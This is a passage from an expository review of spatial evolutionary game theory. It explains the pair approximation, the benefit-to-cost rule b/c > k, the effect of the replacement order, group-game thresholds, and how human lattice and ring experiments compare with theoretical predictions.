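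The intermediate minimum works because defectors hurt themselves by spreading. In the ordinary game, a defector who converts a neighbour loses only that neighbour's contributions. When a group has just enough contributors, losing one reduces every member's payoff to nothing, including the defectors'. The best minimum was intermediate for every group size that Szolnoki and Perc tried, from 5 to 25 players, on both square and triangular lattices.

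## What can be calculated: the pair approximation and the rule that b/c must exceed k

A simulation finds the threshold for one copying rule, one lattice and one noise level at a time. A formula would be more general, but an exact one is hard to get because the number of possible patterns of cooperators and defectors doubles with every added player. A lattice of 100 players has about 10^30 possible patterns. Theorists simplify the problem either by tracking only pairs of neighbours or by assuming that payoffs have almost no effect on who copies whom.

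### Tracking pairs

The calculation for a well-mixed population uses only the share x of cooperators, so it cannot represent the clusters that form on a lattice. The pair approximation adds a second number, the probability that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates. Together, the two numbers determine the frequency of each kind of neighbouring pair. If half the players cooperate and a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.8, then 40% of pairs are two cooperators, 40% are two defectors and 20% are mixed.

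Hauert and Szabó applied this method to the donation game with noisy copying on a square lattice:

1. Take a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours. Each has three other neighbours.
2. Estimate the probability of each of the 64 possible arrangements of those six players from the pair frequencies alone.
3. For each arrangement, work out both payoffs, how often one player copies the other, and how each copying event changes the number of pairs of each kind.
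4. Add up these changes and find the pair frequencies at which they cancel out.

The approximation lies in the second step. It estimates the frequency of three players in a row, with strategies s, s′ and s″, as

p(s, s′, s″) = p(s, s′) × p(s′, s″) / p(s′).

In the example above, the frequency of three cooperators in a row is 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.32. The formula assumes that players two steps apart are related only through the player between them. But on a square lattice, two of the cooperator's other neighbours are next to two of the defector's, forming loops of four sites that the approximation ignores.

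The pair approximation correctly predicts that cooperators can survive on a lattice, but it puts the survival threshold at u = 0.290, compared with 0.0211 in the simulations. These thresholds correspond to benefit-to-cost ratios of about 4.4 and 48. The approximation also gives the same answer for every network in which players have four neighbours, so it can't explain why cooperators did better with random partners than on the lattice. Pair frequencies contain little information about the shapes of the scattered colonies in which cooperators live near the threshold.

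Tracking larger blocks of sites corrects some of these errors. In the weak dilemma, the pair approximation predicts that the survival threshold rises to T = 2 as noise disappears, but in simulations it falls to 1. Szabó and colleagues repeated the calculation with 2 by 2 blocks, the smallest that contain a loop. The predicted threshold then peaked at intermediate noise and fell to 1 at both extremes, as in the simulations. Using 3 by 3 blocks brought it closer to the simulated values.

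The block has to suit the lattice. On the kagome lattice, blocks of three and five sites gave the correct zero-noise threshold of 3/2. On the lattice made of groups of four players, a four-site block overestimated the threshold, but a block of two neighbouring groups matched the simulations very well when K was below 0.3. Larger blocks soon become impractical, because a 3 by 3 block already has 512 patterns.

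### Deriving the rule

The pair approximation works much better under weak selection, where the neighbours of a vacant site have almost equal chances of filling it. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues used the approximation in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006) to study death-birth replacement in the donation game.

Even purely random replacement produces clusters, because each new player has the same strategy as the neighbour it descends from. The amount of clustering can be calculated without knowing the payoffs. Let q(C|C) be the probability that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q(C|D) the probability that a defector's neighbour does. Ohtsuki and colleagues show that q(C|C) changes at a rate proportional to

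1 − (k − 1)[q(C|C) − q(C|D)],

where k is the number of neighbours. The change stops when the difference between the two probabilities is 1/(k − 1). Among any k − 1 of its neighbours, a cooperator then has on average exactly one more cooperator than a defector has. Clustering reaches this level quickly, while the overall share of cooperators drifts slowly and feels only a slight push from the payoffs.

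Now suppose a player dies, and a cooperator and a defector compete for its site. Both received the same benefit from the dead player, so that part of their payoffs cancels out. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours, including the one that died. The payoffs that remain are

cooperator: (k − 1) q(C|C) b − kc

defector: (k − 1) q(C|D) b

The cooperator's lead is b − kc, so it has the better chance of filling the site when b/c > k.

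Suppose each individual has four neighbours and half the population cooperates. A neighbour of a cooperator then cooperates with probability q(C|C) = 2/3, and a neighbour of a defector with probability q(C|D) = 1/3. If a cooperator and a defector share a neighbour, then on average two of the cooperator's three other neighbours cooperate, compared with one of the defector's. Leaving out the shared neighbour's contribution, which is the same for both, the cooperator's payoff is 2b − 4c and the defector's is b. With c = 1, the cooperator gets 6 and the defector 5 if b = 5, but the cooperator gets 2 and the defector 3 if b = 3.

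Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on rings, lattices and three kinds of random network, with averages of 2 to 10 neighbours per player and a million runs for each case. Cooperators needed a b/c slightly above k in populations of 100, and the gap was smaller in populations of 500. The rule also worked fairly well on networks where players had different numbers of neighbours, when k was the average number. The rule implies that sparse networks support cooperation better than dense ones, a prediction that experimenters later tested with people.

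### Why the number of neighbours matters

The pair approximation ignores loops, so it is surprising that the rule works on lattices, which have many. An exact calculation shows why it does, using the approach of *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016), which traces players' ancestry backwards in time.

If payoffs have no effect, each player's strategy came from a random neighbour, whose strategy came from one of its own neighbours at random, and so on. Tracing a strategy back through its ancestors therefore gives a random walk. Two players whose walks have met share an ancestor and hence a strategy. The longer two walks take to meet on average, the less likely the players are to have the same strategy. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for players one, two and three random steps apart, measured as the total number of steps taken by both walks.

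Under death-birth replacement, the rivals for a vacant site are all neighbours of that site, so they are two steps apart. A cooperator is more likely than its rival to be paying the cost of cooperation, by an amount proportional to t₂. But it is also more likely to be receiving help. Its own neighbours are one step away from it, while its rival's neighbours are three steps away and less likely to be cooperators. This advantage is proportional to t₃ − t₁. Selection therefore favours cooperation when

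b(t₃ − t₁) > c t₂.

On a lattice, the time until the two walks meet depends only on the distance and direction between them, so their meeting is equivalent to a single walk returning to its starting point. With N sites, that return takes N steps on average.

- After one step, N − 1 steps remain on average, so t₁ = N − 1.
- After two steps, the average is one lower, so t₂ = N − 2.
- A third step would reduce it to N − 3, except that one walk in k is back at its starting point after two steps. The third step sends such a walk on a new trip of N steps on average, so t₃ = N − 3 + N/k.

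Substituting these values gives the exact condition for a population of N players:

b/c > (N − 2) / (N/k − 2).

For N = 100 and k = 4, the meeting times are 99, 98 and 122. Cooperation therefore requires 23b > 98c, or b/c above about 4.26. In a very large population the threshold falls to k.

Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, derived this condition for highly symmetrical networks by adding up the effects of an act of help on everyone, weighted by their relatedness to the helper. Their simulations of populations of 6 to 20 players, with three neighbours each, agreed with it. With three neighbours, the critical ratio rises from 3.4 for 36 players to 6 for 10. In *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs* (2011), Chen proved the condition for all networks in which every player has the same number of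 neighbours.

The number of neighbours, k, enters the formula only through 1/k, the probability that a walk returns after two steps. Triangles and longer loops affect only returns after three or more steps, which do not enter the formula for the donation game. The square and kagome lattices therefore have the same threshold under weak selection, although they behave very differently under noisy copying when the noise is low.

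### What it means for selection to favour cooperation

In these results, selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, is more likely to take over the population than it would be if payoffs had no effect. If payoffs had no effect, its chance would be 1/N, because one player's descendants eventually take over and each of the N players is equally likely to be that player.

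For a large population, the approximate solution of Ohtsuki and colleagues simplifies in the donation game to

chance of takeover ≈ 1/N + δ(b − kc)/2,

where δ is the strength of selection and Nδ(b − kc) is small. With 1,000 players, four neighbours, b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the chance is about 0.105%, compared with 0.1% for a neutral type. With b = 3 it is about 0.095%. A lone cooperator nearly always disappears in both cases. If half the players cooperate at the start, their chance of taking over is about 51% when b = 5 and 49% when b = 3. Nothing abrupt happens at b/c = 4.

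The survival threshold in the simulations instead marks where lasting coexistence begins. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) illustrates the contrast using death-birth replacement on a 100 by 100 lattice, in the weak dilemma at T = 1.7. The population drifted quickly to all cooperators or all defectors when selection was weak, but cooperators and defectors coexisted when selection was ten times stronger.

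For games other than the donation game, the comparison with a neutral type can give an ambiguous answer. In large populations with four neighbours, the conditions in Ohtsuki and colleagues' paper give three values for the weak dilemma:

- A lone cooperator does better than a neutral type when T is below 25/13, or about 1.92.
- A lone defector does better than a neutral type when T is above 35/23, or about 1.52.
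- A lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector when T is below 5/3.

When T is between 1.52 and 1.92, each strategy therefore has an advantage when it starts from a single player. This range includes T = 1.7, which may help explain why the two strategies coexisted under stronger selection. In the donation game, all three thresholds coincide at b/c = k.

The value 5/3 is the k = 4 case of σ = (k + 1)/(k − 1), which *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* calls the structure coefficient. Under weak selection and death-birth replacement, cooperators are more likely than defectors to take over when σR + S > T + σP. In a large well-mixed population σ is 1, so σ measures how much extra weight the network gives to meetings between players with the same strategy.

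A third definition of success is that a few cooperators become more common at first. Ohtsuki and colleagues cite a model by van Baalen and Rand in which some sites are empty and the condition is b/c > k²/(k − 1). With four neighbours, b/c must exceed about 5.3. This condition applies only to the beginning of an invasion, whereas the chance of takeover depends on the whole process.

### The objection from birth-death replacement

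Ohtsuki and colleagues found that reversing the order of birth and death stops selection from ever favouring cooperation, however large b/c is.

Direct neighbours now compete with each other, and the offspring of one replaces the other. A cooperator next to a defector still has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has, but the defector also has the cooperator itself as a neighbour. So both receive the same amount of help on average, and only the cooperator bears the cost of helping.

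The meeting times give the same result. Rivals are one step apart and a rival's neighbours are two steps away, so the condition becomes

b(t₂ − t₁) > c t₁, or −b > c(N − 1),

which is impossible when b and c are positive. Taylor and colleagues showed that this result holds whatever the network's structure, as long as it is symmetrical enough. A cooperator's help to a neighbour comes at the expense of players who are, on average, more closely related to the cooperator than the neighbour is.

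Imitation is an intermediate case. A player either keeps its strategy or adopts a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness, so its own payoff affects whether it changes. Defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators there, so they are less likely to change. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that cooperation under imitation requires b/c > k + 2, or b/c > 6 with four neighbours.

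Births and deaths in real populations follow no fixed order, so it would be troubling if the evolution of cooperation depended on which came first. Zukewich and colleagues therefore studied a model in which each step is death-birth with some probability and birth-death otherwise. They found that cooperation could evolve unless every step was birth-death.

If a fraction p of the steps are death-birth and the rest are birth-death, adding the two conditions in those proportions gives b/c > k/p in a large population. With four neighbours, the threshold is 8 for an equal mixture and 40 if only one step in ten is death-birth. The threshold rises steadily as death-birth steps become rarer, and pure birth-death replacement is the limiting case.

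The order of events isn't what matters. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, compared four rules by varying both the order and which step depends on payoffs.

| First step | Second step | Can selection favour cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Random death | Birth depends on payoff | Yes, when b/c > k |
| Random birth | Death depends on payoff | Yes, when b/c > k |
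| Birth depends on payoff | Random death | No |
| Death depends on payoff | Random birth | No |

Cooperation can succeed when payoffs affect the second step. In the second row of the table, for example, a random player reproduces and its neighbours compete to avoid being replaced. These competitors are two steps apart, like the rivals for a vacant site, because they are all neighbours of the same player. We can't tell from the mathematics whether a real population resembles the top or bottom half of the table, because that depends on how its members compete.

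Allen and colleagues also allowed players to spend more time with some neighbours than with others, provided that everyone spends the same total time interacting. The threshold is then an "effective degree", which is 1 divided by the probability that a player who chooses a neighbour twice, in proportion to time spent together, chooses the same one both times. Suppose every player on a square lattice spends 70% of its time with one neighbour and 10% with each of the other three. That probability is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, so the effective degree is 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Cooperation then needs a benefit about 1.9 times its cost, compared with 4 times when players divide their time equally.

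The objection holds for any starting arrangement. In *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) compared the cooperators' chance of takeover with their initial share of the population for every possible arrangement of cooperators and defectors. They found that selection never favours cooperation under birth-death replacement.

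Under death-birth replacement, the critical b/c ratio approaches k in large populations, however the cooperators are arranged. In small populations, it depends on the arrangement. Placing a second cooperator next to the first lowers the critical ratio, but on some networks no ratio is high enough for certain arrangements of several cooperators, even though a lone cooperator would have a finite critical ratio.

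### Why 4 and 48 do not contradict each other

With four neighbours, cooperation needs a b/c of 4 under death-birth replacement and weak selection, but about 48 in Hauert and Szabó's simulations of noisy copying at K = 0.1. Very high noise, which weakens selection, makes cooperation impossible under noisy copying, so the strength of selection alone does not explain the difference.

The reason is that noisy copying compares a player with one direct neighbour, as birth-death replacement in effect does, so at very high noise, where selection is weak, no b/c is high enough. This agrees with simulations of the weak dilemma, in which the survival threshold falls back to T = 1 as the noise K increases.

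| Rule | Whose payoffs compete | Critical b/c, large population | With k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth, weak selection | neighbours of a vacant site | k | 4 |
| Imitation, weak selection | a player and all its neighbours | k + 2 | 6 |
| Birth-death, weak selection | direct neighbours | none | none |
| Noisy copying, very high noise | direct neighbours | none | none |
| Noisy copying, K = 0.1 | direct neighbours | found by simulation | about 48 |

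Cooperators can survive at K = 0.1 because selection there is strong. Strong selection changes the clusters, so a cooperator no longer has just one extra cooperating neighbour on average, and large payoff differences nearly always decide who copies whom. The weak-selection formulas therefore don't apply.

The two figures also measure different kinds of success. At b/c = 5, death-birth replacement gives a lone cooperator a slightly better chance of taking over the population than a neutral type would have, but this does not establish whether cooperators would persist on a large lattice. At b/c = 50, noisy copying at K = 0.1 lets cooperators persist almost indefinitely on a large lattice, but as a small minority.

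Two other results match the weak-selection rule's threshold of 4 for four neighbours, exactly or nearly, but only by coincidence. The pair approximation predicts a threshold of 4.4 for noisy copying, which is close to 4 but wrong for that game. Under best-neighbour copying with four neighbours per player, a square cluster of cooperators grows at its corners when b/c is above 4. With eight neighbours, straight edges still advance when b/c is above 4, whereas the weak-selection rule requires b/c to be above 8.

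### Critical enhancement factors in group games

In the two-player public goods game, b/c equals r/(2 − r), so a critical b/c of 4 corresponds to r = 1.6. Han, Chen and Szolnoki (2024), in *When selection pays*, extended this result to larger groups. In their model, a player forms groups of size G with every possible selection of G − 1 of its k neighbours, and earns only from those groups. Under death-birth replacement and weak selection, cooperation succeeds when

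r > kG / (k + G − 1).

The threshold for r is 8/5, or 1.6, for pairs with four neighbours, and 10/3 for groups of five with eight neighbours. Han and colleagues checked the second value numerically and found that cooperators took over at r = 3.34 and died out at 3.33. They used the equation they had derived from the pair approximation, so the check confirms their algebra but doesn't test the approximation. The formula is still exact for large populations, because players benefit only from their direct neighbours, and the argument from meeting times gives the same result.

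In the standard game, players also earn from the groups their neighbours host. Han and colleagues quote an earlier result for this case, also from the pair approximation:

r > (k + 1)² / (k + 3).

With four neighbours, that is 25/7, or about 3.57. If players earned only from their own group of five, the first formula would give 2.5. Overlapping groups therefore make cooperation harder under weak selection, although they lowered the survival threshold from about 4.6 to 3.74 under noisy copying. Under death-birth replacement, a contribution that reaches players two steps away helps the contributor's rivals for vacant sites.

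The figures 3.57 and 3.74 are close, but they don't confirm each other. For noisy copying at very high noise, the meeting times give a threshold of r = 5, the same value that Takiguchi and Nemoto derived for their random network.

Triangles do matter in the standard game, because contributions travel two steps and the calculation then involves walks that return after three. Wang, Li and Szolnoki point out that the pair approximation misses this effect. Carrying the meeting times one step further gives, for a large population,

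r > (k + 1)² / [k + 3 + (k − 1)𝒞],

where 𝒞 is the clustering coefficient, the fraction of pairs of a player's neighbours who are themselves neighbours.

| Lattice | k | 𝒞 | Critical r, pair approximation | Critical r, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, four neighbours | 4 | 0 | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Kagome | 4 | 1/3 | 3.57 | 3.13 |
| Square, eight neighbours | 8 | 3/7 | 7.36 | 5.79 |

The last value matches the 5.79 that Wang and Su calculated. Triangles lower the threshold because some of the benefit that travels two steps comes back to the contributor's direct neighbours.

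The pair approximation is also unreliable when the benefit isn't proportional to the number of contributors. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, studied the volunteer's dilemma, in which one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group. With eight neighbours, the approximation gives a critical benefit-to-cost ratio of about 8.8, slightly below the 9 required in a well-mixed population. In simulations with 100 players, the approximation worked well on random networks but underestimated the critical ratio on lattices. On lattices with six or eight neighbours, the simulated critical ratio was higher than in a well-mixed population, so the lattice made cooperation harder.

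### Recent extensions and their limits

Much of the recent work keeps the replacement rule and changes the game. Wang, Li and Szolnoki explain that this is the easier kind of extension, because ancestry under neutral drift doesn't depend on payoffs, so only the last part of the calculation changes. A new replacement rule requires redoing the whole calculation.

In *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (2025), players can contribute any amount, and benefits can rise steadily, level off or follow an S-shaped curve. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) covers networks where some players have many more connections than others. It represents a group game by adding a link from each player to itself, because contributors get back part of what they put in. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary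 Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026), the game can change over time, so the benefit of cooperation varies.

All three use the same kind of weak-selection or pair-based analysis, and none overcomes the main obstacle, strong selection. Allen and colleagues note that predicting the outcome on an arbitrary network when selection isn't weak is a PSPACE-complete problem, and no efficient method is known for problems in that class.

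Even under weak selection, irregular networks require heavy computation. The exact method finds a meeting time for every pair of players, which means solving about N² equations for N players. According to Wang, Li and Szolnoki, a network of about 1,000 players needs more memory than a laptop has, and the largest population solved this way in the literature has about 5,000. The same laptop can easily simulate a lattice of 160,000 players.

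## Experiments with people and microbes

Simulated players follow the copying rule the modeller gives them. When people play for money on a lattice, the experimenter controls the payoffs, the neighbours and what each player can see, but not how players decide.

Three teams ran similar lattice experiments. Each lattice's edges wrapped around, and all players chose simultaneously. In each round, a player picked one action to use against all their neighbours, then saw what each neighbour had done and earned. Players never learned who their neighbours were. For comparison, each team also ran a version in which players changed places every round, so that clusters of cooperators could not last.

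In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues divided 400 biology students at three German universities into groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds on a 4 by 4 lattice, with four neighbours per player. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout and ten got new ones every round. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each, while a defector earned €0.40 from a cooperator, who got nothing. Subtracting €0.10 from every payoff gives a donation game with b = €0.30 and c = €0.10, so b/c was 3.

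In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) put 169 students in Madrid on a 13 by 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. The students played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, 60 with new neighbours every round, and then 58 more with fixed neighbours.

The largest experiment involved 1,229 pupils aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in the Spanish region of Aragon. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, placed 625 of them on a 25 by 25 lattice with four neighbours each. The other 604 played on a network where pupils had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 with new ones every round.

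In both Spanish experiments, each player earned 7 for mutual cooperation, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. These payoffs correspond to the weak dilemma with T = 10/7, or about 1.43.

### What each copying rule predicts

Best-neighbour copying can produce a lot of cooperation at this temptation, T = 1.43. With eight neighbours, Segovia-Martin's simulations ended with about 88% cooperators for T between 7/5 and 3/2. Grujić and colleagues simulated the rule on a lattice as small as the one in their experiment and found that either nobody or nearly everybody ended up cooperating, depending on the starting pattern. With four neighbours, cooperators and defectors coexist in constantly changing patterns for T between 4/3 and 3/2.

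Noisy copying predicts that cooperators die out. With four neighbours, the survival threshold is about T = 1.07 at K = 0.5 and not much higher at any other noise level. With eight neighbours, cooperators in Szabó and Tőke's simulations died out before T reached 1.4, even though self-interaction, which the experiments left out, helped them.

| | Eight neighbours, T = 1.43 | Four neighbours, T = 1.43 |
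|---|---|---|
| Best-neighbour copying | none or nearly all, on a 13 by 13 lattice | lasting coexistence, constantly changing |
| Noisy copying | none | none |
| People, later rounds | about 20% | about 30% |

An experiment at T = 1.43 therefore tests both the effect of the lattice and the copying rule. Low cooperation could mean that the lattice doesn't help cooperators, or that people don't copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. People's actual behaviour matched neither prediction.

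The German experiment was less favourable to cooperation. Its b/c was 3, below the 4 needed under death-birth replacement with weak selection and far below the value of about 48 needed under noisy copying at K = 0.1. Only best-neighbour copying would have given the lattice a clear advantage.

### Cooperation with fixed and changing neighbours

In the German groups, 70.0% of players with fixed neighbours cooperated in the first round, compared with 70.6% of those whose neighbours changed. Cooperation then declined in both conditions, and Traulsen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two over the 25 rounds.

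In the Madrid experiment, cooperation started above 50% and settled at a low level after about 25 rounds. It stayed around 20% while neighbours were changing. When players had fixed neighbours again, 32% cooperated at first, but cooperation soon fell back to about 20%.

In Aragon, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to around 30%. The two curves were almost identical, although models had suggested that uneven networks should be especially good for cooperators. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026), which used these data as a benchmark for language models, gives the average share of rounds in which players cooperated.

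| Aragon experiment | Fixed neighbours | New neighbours every round |
|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Uneven network | 0.41 | 0.32 |

The lattice seems to raise cooperation by eight percentage points, but the order of play could account for this. The same pupils played with fixed neighbours first, when they had no experience and most of them cooperated. By the time their neighbours began to change, they had seen cooperation decline for 51 rounds. The Madrid experiment shows how much experience can matter, since cooperation started about 20 points lower in the second spell with fixed neighbours than in the first. The German experiment avoids this problem by having separate groups play the two versions, and the difference disappears.

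### How people decide

In the first rounds, 62% of the German students' choices matched best-neighbour copying. The share that didn't fell by about 4% per round, from 38% to roughly 15% by the end.

These figures exaggerate how much people copied. Players had only two actions to choose from, so many choices fit the rule by accident. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the German data and found that the best-paid player in a neighbourhood was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be copying the best neighbour. When they shuffled the players' positions in the data but kept each player's sequence of choices, the apparent copying fell only slightly, though the difference was statistically significant. The same test on the Madrid data showed no more copying than chance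 would produce, and none of the Madrid students reported copying the best neighbour.

People also changed their actions when all their neighbours were acting the same way they were. In the German groups, cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 28% of the time, although this happened in only 45 cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25% of the time, in 1,400 cases.

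Clusters can't last long at such rates. If each of the nine cooperators in a block independently keeps cooperating with probability 72%, the whole block survives a round about 5% of the time. Under best-neighbour copying without mistakes, the same block could last forever. The reanalysis fitted three rules to the German data and simulated each with fixed and with changing neighbours. The lattice made a difference only under best-neighbour copying with all random choices removed.

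Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, placed 20 people on an 8 by 8 grid and let them move to adjacent empty cells between rounds, with payoffs equivalent to b/c = 3. Small groups of cooperators formed in most sessions but dissolved within a few rounds as those at the edge left or began to defect. Cooperation started at about 40% and settled near 20%, so being able to move away from defectors did not prevent the decline.

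### Mood and the missing threshold

In the Madrid experiment, players' choices depended on what they had just done and on how many of their neighbours had just cooperated. Players who had cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had also cooperated. In the final part of the experiment, their chance of cooperating again was above 50% when at least three of their eight neighbours had cooperated. Players who had defected seldom switched to cooperating, and were slightly less likely to switch when more of their neighbours had cooperated.

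Grujić and colleagues call people who behave like this "moody conditional cooperators". They counted 91 among the 169 players in the final part. Another 69 always or mostly defected, whatever their neighbours did, and nine always or mostly cooperated. The three types earned similar amounts, so players had little reason to change type.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found the same pattern in Aragon. They also checked whether players responded to the largest difference in earnings between cooperators and defectors in their neighbourhood. This difference did not predict what players did next, even though the screen showed every neighbour's earnings.

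The evidence from Germany is less clear. Players there were more likely to switch when a neighbour using the other action had earned more, as a copying rule would predict. But a player's earnings depend on how many neighbours cooperate, so earnings and cooperation are hard to separate in these data. The reanalysis found that moody conditional cooperation also described the German choices.

Straight-line fits to the Aragon data show what this behaviour implies. On the lattice, the chance that a player cooperated in the next round was:

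| Player's last action | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Defected | 35% | 20% |

Suppose a share x of the population cooperates and players are not clustered. Cooperation is then steady when

x = x(0.457 + 0.122x) + (1 − x)(0.350 − 0.149x).

The first term counts cooperators who cooperate again, and the second counts defectors who switch. The solution is x ≈ 0.37, the same as the measured average. They agree partly because the fits come from the same rounds, but the equation still helps identify what affects cooperation. It doesn't include temptation, payoffs or the number of neighbours, so the lattice can affect the result only by clustering cooperators. This effect is small. If the neighbours of cooperators were ten percentage points more likely to cooperate than the average player, x would rise from about 37% to 38%.

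Neither threshold exists for players like these, because neither cooperators nor defectors can die out. In the next round, about a third of defectors with no cooperating neighbours cooperate, and about 42% of cooperators surrounded by cooperators defect. Gracia-Lázaro (2012) reached the same conclusion in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, using a model that mixed cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, in which population structure neither helped nor hindered cooperation.

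This argument assumes that people respond the same way when the payoffs change. Each lattice experiment used a single set of payoffs, so none of them could test that assumption or look for a threshold. People who cooperate 37% of the time at T = 1.43 might cooperate far more at T = 1.05.

It is also unclear why people behave this way. Grujić and colleagues attributed the behaviour in the Madrid experiment to reciprocity, because players who had cooperated stopped responding positively to cooperative neighbours once those neighbours changed every round. In the German data, however, the pattern was much the same with fixed and changing neighbours, and players have no reason to reward neighbours for helping if they won't meet them in the next round. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) instead tries to explain the behaviour by how players learn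 from their own earnings.

### Rings where cooperation lasted

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) did vary the payoffs in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, to test Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule that b/c must exceed k. Players were arranged in a ring and connected to the nearest one, two or three people on each side, so k was 2, 4 or 6. Cooperating cost 10 points per neighbour and gave each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, so b/c was also 2, 4 or 6. As in the lattice experiments, players chose one action for all their neighbours and then saw everyone's choices and earnings.

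The first experiment used only b/c = 6 and k = 2. At Yale University, 109 students played 50 rounds in sessions of about eight people. Cooperation stayed high when players kept their places on the ring and declined when they changed places every round. The difference was significant over the second half of the game.

The second experiment recruited 1,163 people online to play 15 rounds in groups of about 24. It covered all nine combinations of b/c and k, with four groups for each. Three combinations satisfied the rule:

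| | b/c = 2 | b/c = 4 | b/c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | equal | **above k** | **above k** |
| k = 4 | below k | equal | **above k** |
| k = 6 | below k | below k | equal |

Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game when b/c exceeded k, but kept falling in the other six combinations taken together. In the last round, cooperation was significantly higher when b/c exceeded k than when the two were equal. It did not differ significantly between the "equal" and "below" combinations.

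The players also clustered as the theory requires. Rand and colleagues found that cooperators had a clearly larger share of cooperating neighbours than defectors did only when b/c exceeded k. Defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators in that case, but they did in the other combinations. When players changed places every round, cooperation declined even with b/c above k.

A higher b/c makes cooperation more attractive on any network, and the three successful combinations had higher ratios on average than the rest. Rand and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for b/c. Cooperation still depended on whether the ratio exceeded k, although the evidence for the last round was weaker (P = 0.047, compared with 0.002 before).

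The rule is exact only for large populations. For a ring of 24 players, the exact condition is b/c above 2.2 with two neighbours and above 5.5 with four. All three successful combinations satisfy these stricter conditions, though b/c = 6 with four neighbours only narrowly.

The experiment locates the threshold only roughly. With two neighbours it lies between b/c = 2 and 4, and with four neighbours between 4 and 6. With six neighbours no tested ratio was high enough, so the experiment gives only a lower limit. A rule such as b/c > k + 1 would divide the nine combinations in the same way.

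Lasting cooperation is also a stronger result than the theory predicts. Under weak selection, a b/c ratio just above k only slightly improves cooperators' chance of taking over. The theory does not predict that cooperation will stay high for 50 rounds, or that it will collapse within 15 when b/c is a little lower.

### Why the results differ

Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments failed because their payoffs were unfavourable. To compare games that don't have a simple b and c, they use the ratio

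(R + T − P − S) / (T + P − R − S),

which equals b/c in the donation game. For the Spanish payoffs it is 17/3, or about 5.7. The next table puts the experiments on this scale, and adds how often cooperators switched to defection when all their neighbours were cooperating. The figure for Aragon comes from the straight-line fit.

| Experiment | Ratio | Neighbours | Surrounded cooperators who then defected | Did cooperation hold? |
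|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 4 by 4 lattice | 3 | 4 | 28% | no |
| Madrid, 13 by 13 lattice | 5.7 | 8 | not reported | no |
| Aragon, 25 by 25 lattice | 5.7 | 4 | about 42% | no |
| Online rings, b/c not above k | 2 to 6 | 2 to 6 | 14% | no |
| Online rings, b/c above k | 4 or 6 | 2 or 4 | 5% | yes |

The German and Madrid results fit the rule, because the ratio was below the number of neighbours. The Aragon result does not fit, because cooperation declined on the lattice as it had elsewhere, even though the ratio was well above 4. Cooperation did no better on Aragon's uneven network, where players had only 3.1 neighbours on average.

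Rand and colleagues give two reasons for discounting the Aragon result. The experimenters ran each network only once, and school pupils may have experimented more than older players. The first point is true, but a lattice of 625 people contains many separate neighbourhoods, and a general tendency for cooperation to hold should have been visible in at least some of them. The second is more persuasive because, in theory, random switching breaks up clusters and raises the b/c ratio that cooperators need. Rand and colleagues calculate that the 5.1% switching rate on their successful rings raises the critical b/c from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 with four, and a rate of 42% would raise it much further.

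But random switching may be a result of failing cooperation as well as a cause. On the online rings, surrounded cooperators switched to defection almost three times as often when the payoffs were unfavourable. Players who expect cooperation to collapse have good reason to defect first. The switching rate in Aragon therefore doesn't show that pupils were careless, or explain why they lost confidence at payoffs that satisfied the rule.

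An earlier experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel is a second exception. Cooperation did not hold in it either, even though b/c was 5 and each player had four neighbours. Players had to work out the payoffs from what they and their neighbours earned, which probably encouraged them to experiment.

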